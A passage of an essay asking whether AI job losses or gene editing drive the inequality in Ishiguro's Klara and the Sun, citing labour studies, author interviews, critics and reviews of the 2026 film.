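A large Danish study also found little sign of substitution. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but on average their earnings and hours hardly changed, and the results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The data stopped in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own. The study also provided little evidence about people whom employers never hired.

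*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) uses ADP payroll records of millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself, and was absent where it mostly helps a person do it.

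This is the best evidence for substitution among these studies, but there are other possible explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The study compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of a firm's general troubles, but it can't entirely exclude the possibility that firms cut junior programmers for other reasons.

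If the finding is right, substitution is affecting the generations in the opposite order from the novel. Paul, an established engineer, loses his job while his daughter prepares for a career, whereas in the American data experienced workers are still employed and young people struggle to get hired. Employers find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss a colleague, but a firm that goes long enough without hiring beginners will run short of experienced people, unless machines can replace them too by then.

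The share of US income that workers receive in pay and benefits has fallen over the past few decades, which fits Ishiguro's worry about money. The share would fall if machines were doing more of the work, but it can also fall without anyone losing a job, if profits rise faster than pay. Much of the fall came before chatbots existed, and economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the power of very large companies.

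Petr, a Czech translator who subtitles American series on Netflix, still has his job but has lost much of what he liked about it. The journalist Sarah O'Connor came across him while researching a book on AI and work. Klassekampen's Norwegian article *Hva om KI ikke stjeler jobben din* ("What if AI doesn't steal your job", 2026) reports that he enjoyed making a joke written for Americans funny to people in Prague. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, his clients began sending him subtitles that AI had already translated, and his job became checking them. His experience may not be typical, but employment figures would not show a change like this. In the novel, Paul lost his job but says his life is better without it.

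## Does AI cause the inequality in the novel?

The argument for blaming AI links Paul's lost job to Rick's poor chances of going to college. On this account, machines have made good jobs scarce, so a college place matters more and parents choose lifting to secure one. Colleges then shut out unlifted children like Rick, so machines have harmed him before he has looked for a job.

Ishiguro makes the first and last steps plain. His characters have words for people who lost their work to machines, and only one good college still accepts unlifted applicants. Readers have to infer most of what comes between, including the parents' reasoning. Characters assume that a young person without a degree has poor prospects, but readers have to work out that machines have taken the other jobs. The Nation says that lifting was meant to help Josie compete for a college place, and that Chrissie hopes to secure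 her future among the "swelling ranks" of the post-employed. That is a sensible guess about Chrissie's motive, but the reasons she gives Rick are Josie's hunger for life and a chance she couldn't deny her. An ambitious mother could give the same reasons in a country with plenty of work.

The order of events is uncertain too. Chrissie apparently chose lifting for Sal years before she chose it for Josie. If machines had not yet taken many professional jobs when she chose it for Sal, fear of unemployment can't have been her reason that time. Klara seldom learns when anything happened before she arrived, so it is hard to tell whether they had.

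### Gene editing without the machines

If Ishiguro had kept lifting and left out the machines, parents would still want their children to get into good colleges, as they do today, and some would pay for an advantage and accept the risk. Colleges could still prefer lifted children. Rick would still be excluded, though his life might be easier.

Ishiguro seems to have attributed the divide to gene editing rather than AI. CRISPR alone was enough to make him fear a savage meritocracy, and his lecture didn't say that AI would drive gene editing. In a 2021 NPR interview with Ari Shapiro, *Author Kazuo Ishiguro Explores Love, Loneliness And Connection*, he said that divisions were appearing among the novel's humans because some young people had benefited from gene editing in childhood and others hadn't. He didn't mention jobs in this explanation.

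If Ishiguro had kept the machines and left out lifting, good jobs would be just as scarce, and families would compete for college places using tutors, money and old friends on the admissions committee. Helen would still be short of tutors and money. But Rick is clever, and colleges couldn't reject him for being unlifted.

The invented example of 100 children and 10 college places can separate the two causes more exactly. In its second version, a place was worth 100 points, the 5% risk of illness counted as a loss of 15, and about 66 parents chose lifting. The 100 points stand for the difference between life with a degree and life without one. This difference grows when machines take the decent jobs that people without degrees used to do. If many of those jobs still existed, it might be only 10 or 20 points.

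| Advantage of a college place | Parents who choose lifting | Children who fall seriously ill, on average | Places for unlifted children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 points** | 66 | 3.3 | 0 |
| **20 points** | 13 | 0.65 | 0 |
| **10 points** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When a place is worth 20 points, 13 lifted children compete for the 10 places. Each has a 77% chance, worth about 15 points, which just covers the risk of lifting. A fourteenth parent would lose by lifting a child. Far fewer children fall ill than before, but the unlifted still get no places because colleges admit lifted children first. They now lose 20 points by missing out, instead of 100. When a place is worth 10 points, the risk isn't worth taking, and everyone enters the lottery.

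In this example, job losses affect how many parents risk lifting their children and how badly the losers do. If a college place is valuable enough for some parents to choose lifting, the colleges' preference for lifted children determines who the losers are. AI therefore contributes a lot to the inequality, but it is not the reason that Rick loses out rather than some less able child.

More capable AI could also end the contest. If machines could do everything a graduate can, a degree would not lead to a job, and parents would have no career reason to endanger a child. In the novel, machines have taken enough good jobs to frighten parents but have left enough to be worth competing for. Ishiguro doesn't indicate how long this could last. Even though Josie has been lifted, she might finish college and find that a machine has taken the job she wanted.

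### The people who make the rules

AI can also create inequality by deciding who gets what. Ishiguro told WIRED in 2021 that people might build the prejudices of their own time into "black boxes", systems that nobody could later open and correct. He said older injustices were at least visible, so later generations could object to them and undo them. He also doubted that a human supervisor could keep up with such systems.

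Ishiguro could easily have had a machine judge Rick's application, but Rick has to face Vance, who runs a scholarship committee and has held a grudge for 27 years. People also made the rule against tutoring Rick, and they could repeal it. An unlifted applicant can see exactly who is keeping him out, even if knowing this doesn't help him.

If machines have left few good jobs, colleges might be justified in training only the most able students, but they would still need to test Rick before rejecting him to find out whether he is one of them.

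In October 2026, Ishiguro told Dua Lipa that parents' choices concerned him more than machines taking over. This gives some support to putting human decisions first, but less than it seems to, because Service95 paraphrases him and "machines taking over" can mean either robots seizing power or software doing an engineer's job. He had told WIRED that robots seizing power did not particularly worry him, but in the same interview he took the loss of jobs very seriously. He may have been dismissing only the first of these when he spoke to Dua Lipa.

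Parents' choices are not entirely free either. Chrissie could refuse lifting for Josie, but she couldn't bring back the jobs lost to machines or make colleges accept an unlifted girl.

### Lifted children as a second kind of AI

WIRED's introduction to its interview avoids choosing between AI and gene editing by counting both as AI. It describes two kinds of artificial intelligence in the novel: machines that work in offices and keep teenagers company, and children whose intelligence has been genetically upgraded. If lifted children are a form of AI, then AI causes nearly all the inequality in the book, but only because the term then covers nearly every possible cause.

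The comparison between AI and lifting has some merit, because both turn intelligence into something people can make and sell, and both reduce the value of the ability a child like Rick was born with. He is a little like a weaver after the power loom arrived, still skilled but no longer able to get very far on that skill.

The differences matter more for jobs. A company can copy a program and run it in a thousand offices, so one successful system could displace a whole profession. A lifted child is one person who takes about twenty years to grow up and then needs a job. Additional machines reduce the number of good jobs, while additional lifted children increase the competition for them. WIRED's wording also makes it harder to notice that the machines put lifted children at risk too.

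Lifted children and machines also have very different standing. Ishiguro told Shapiro that the humans don't know whether Klara is like a vacuum cleaner, a servant, a guest, another child in the family or another adult. He called their world "in flux", with several versions of hierarchy competing.

If this society ranked everyone by intelligence, Klara should rank fairly high, since she is one of the most observant characters in the book despite her mistakes about the Sun. In the shop, Josie promises her a place in the bedroom, "not in some cupboard or anything" (quoted in The Nation), and means it at the time. Yet Klara moves into a utility room when Josie outgrows her, as The New Republic describes. Klara has learned a great deal since the shop, but she was there to be a companion, and Josie no longer needs one.

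This fits Ishiguro's answer when Shapiro asked why he keeps writing about class. He said he was probably more interested in hierarchies, or caste systems, and that class was perhaps a subtler term. People can sometimes leave a class by making money or marrying well, while a caste normally fixes their position at birth. Rick's position is closer to caste, because no exam result can change it. The comparison is imperfect, because his mother could perhaps have paid to have him lifted, a possibility Klara never had.

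*The Nation* compares AFs with real people who do care work and emotional labour, and contrasts them with the clones in *Never Let Me Go*. The clones live out of sight, which makes it easier for others to use their organs. AFs live with their owners and hear their secrets, but are still thrown away. Some readers will object that a robot can't be exploited if it feels nothing, and the novel leaves open how much Klara feels. Whatever she feels, machines in this society have pushed engineers like Paul out of the professional elite, while machines like Klara rank below everyone else in the house.

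Klara's low position also raises the question of who gained when Paul lost his job, since the machine that replaced him received neither his salary nor his prestige. Some of the money presumably went to the owners of Kimball Refrigeration, or to its customers through lower prices. Readers have to guess, because Ishiguro shows almost nothing of those owners. A woman outside a theatre can shout at Klara about jobs because Klara, unlike the owners, is standing in front of her.

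### A distorted mirror

Ishiguro told Shapiro that prophecy didn't interest him much and that he wanted a "distorted mirror reflection of what we have now". In the same year he told the Guardian that this was not a "weird fantasy". The two remarks are compatible, because a distorted reflection still shows something real.

Few professionals had lost their jobs to AI when Ishiguro was writing the book, but wealthy parents were already buying their children every advantage they could, and many able young people were already missing out. If the novel reflects that society, the inequality in it can't have come mainly from AI. AI and gene editing would be part of how the novel distorts that society, by enlarging a contest that was already going on. The Nation also reads the book as being about the present, and suggests that Paul's claim to share his life with "some very fine people" may echo Donald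 Trump, who used the phrase after the white supremacist march in Charlottesville in 2017.

If engineers lose their jobs as they do in the novel, that would not show that Ishiguro had understood the causes, because the match could be a coincidence. The novel's screen lessons matched real events by coincidence. When the book came out in 2021, millions of children were studying at home on screens, as Josie does. Ishiguro explained in WNYC's *Kazuo Ishiguro Draws On His Songwriting Past To Write Novels* that he had finished it before the pandemic, which took him completely by surprise. He had been writing about a society that was changing profoundly and "doesn't quite know how to reorganize itself".

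A novel is poor evidence about causes because the author arranges them. Ishiguro could have machines take Paul's job and Chrissie choose lifting, but this does not show that real parents would react the same way. He can, however, make the connection believable. A reader who would dismiss lifting as monstrous may finish the book understanding how an affectionate mother could agree to it, and may then recognise a milder form of the same reasoning at home. Ishiguro hoped for something like this. He told WIRED that novelists and the makers of big television series had a large part to play in starting a more urgent discussion of these technologies, citing *Westworld* as an example.

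Critics disagree about how much the social background matters. Damon Linker, in The Week, puts meritocracy at the centre of the novel. The New Republic complains that the world is under-explained, because Klara has no reason to reveal the year or other details that would show how this society grew out of the present one. It reads the book as a parable about parenthood and likens Klara to the tree in Shel Silverstein's *The Giving Tree*, a children's story in which a tree lets a boy take everything it has. The New York Review of Books reads all Ishiguro's novels as concerned with caring for other people and with the abuse of that care.

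The complaint about missing detail is fair, and anyone trying to work out what caused the inequality will notice the gaps. But Ishiguro's own comments support the critics who put personal relationships first. He told Shapiro that the central question was whether AI, gene editing and big data would change how people relate to each other, even within a family, and whether the nature of love might change. He also said that his recent characters are caught in a cruel fate and try to treat one another decently. He doesn't need to explain how that fate came about to write about how they respond to it.

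But love and inequality are connected in the novel. The Nation argues that the book's political power comes from its treatment of love, which can make people complicit in harm. The argument about AI is missing this step, because scarce jobs lead to gene editing only when parents are frightened enough for their children to choose it. The parents who care most about their children's futures may be the easiest to frighten. Each parent who chooses editing then makes the competition a little harder for everyone else's children, without wishing them any harm.

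The Nation takes the argument too far with Rick. He tells Klara that he will always keep searching for someone just like Josie, and the reviewer concludes that Josie is "substitutable" to him, as she is to Chrissie. But young people said such things about a first love before robots existed, and they usually meant that no one could replace that person.

In his conversation with Dua Lipa, Ishiguro returned to the idea of replacing people. Service95 quotes him wondering whether our idea of being human will change if we come to see ourselves as "a set of tendencies" that somebody can map. This would be a less direct way for AI to encourage inequality, because parents and colleges used to seeing a child as a collection of measurements might find it easier to edit her and to rank her. Ishiguro did not make that connection, and colleges were ranking applicants by test scores long before machine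 learning.

### The 2026 film

Taika Waititi's film, with Jenna Ortega as Klara, opened in American cinemas on 23 October 2026. Ishiguro kept his distance from it, telling Lipa that when somebody makes a cover version of your song, you don't look over their shoulder. The film therefore reflects what Waititi and his co-writer, Dahvi Waller, found in the novel rather than what Ishiguro now thinks of it.

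Lifting in the film seems to depend more simply on money. Brian Eggert (2026), in Deep Focus Review's *Klara and the Sun*, describes it as something rich families do to turn their children into "supergeniuses". Cortlyn Kelly (2026), in *Klara and the Sun review*, calls it a popular procedure that went wrong for Josie, and thinks Waititi has watered down the novel's morality. The lifted teenagers are comic snobs. When Rick calls Atlas Brookings a school, one of them tells him it is "an epistemological fortress". One Mann's Movies (2026) praises the line in its review of *Klara and the Sun*.

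Rick has much less to do in the film. Zhang (2026), in *‘Klara and the Sun’ Review*, complains that he is central to the novel but one-dimensional on screen, and that the ideas about genetic engineering don't come across. These problems may be connected, because Rick is the character who shows what a child loses when lifting is refused. With so little of him, lifting is mainly the reason Josie is ill, and viewers could take it for a medical accident in one family.

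Waititi also adds a history that makes AI's part harder to judge. The film takes place after a third world war, which the internet apparently started, and after which the internet was banned. A war on that scale could by itself account for a good deal of hardship and bad government. According to The A.V. Club's *Jenna Ortega outshines the rest of Taika Waititi's cloying A.I. riff* (2026), lifting seems partly to blame for the teenagers' isolation, but the film conveys such background unevenly, and it was probably easier to work into a book than into a film seen from Klara's point of view. James Berardinelli (2026), in Reelviews' *Klara and the Sun*, is harsher, calling AI a plot device that the film hardly explores.

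Waititi's film, however, is more direct than the book about jobs. One Mann's Movies reports that the housekeeper, Melania, is terrified of losing her place to an AF and warns Klara, "You're not replacing me robot". Melania is cold to Klara in the novel too, but there she is worried about Josie rather than her job. The New Republic notes that Klara later traces the coldness to larger fears about what may be happening around the girl.
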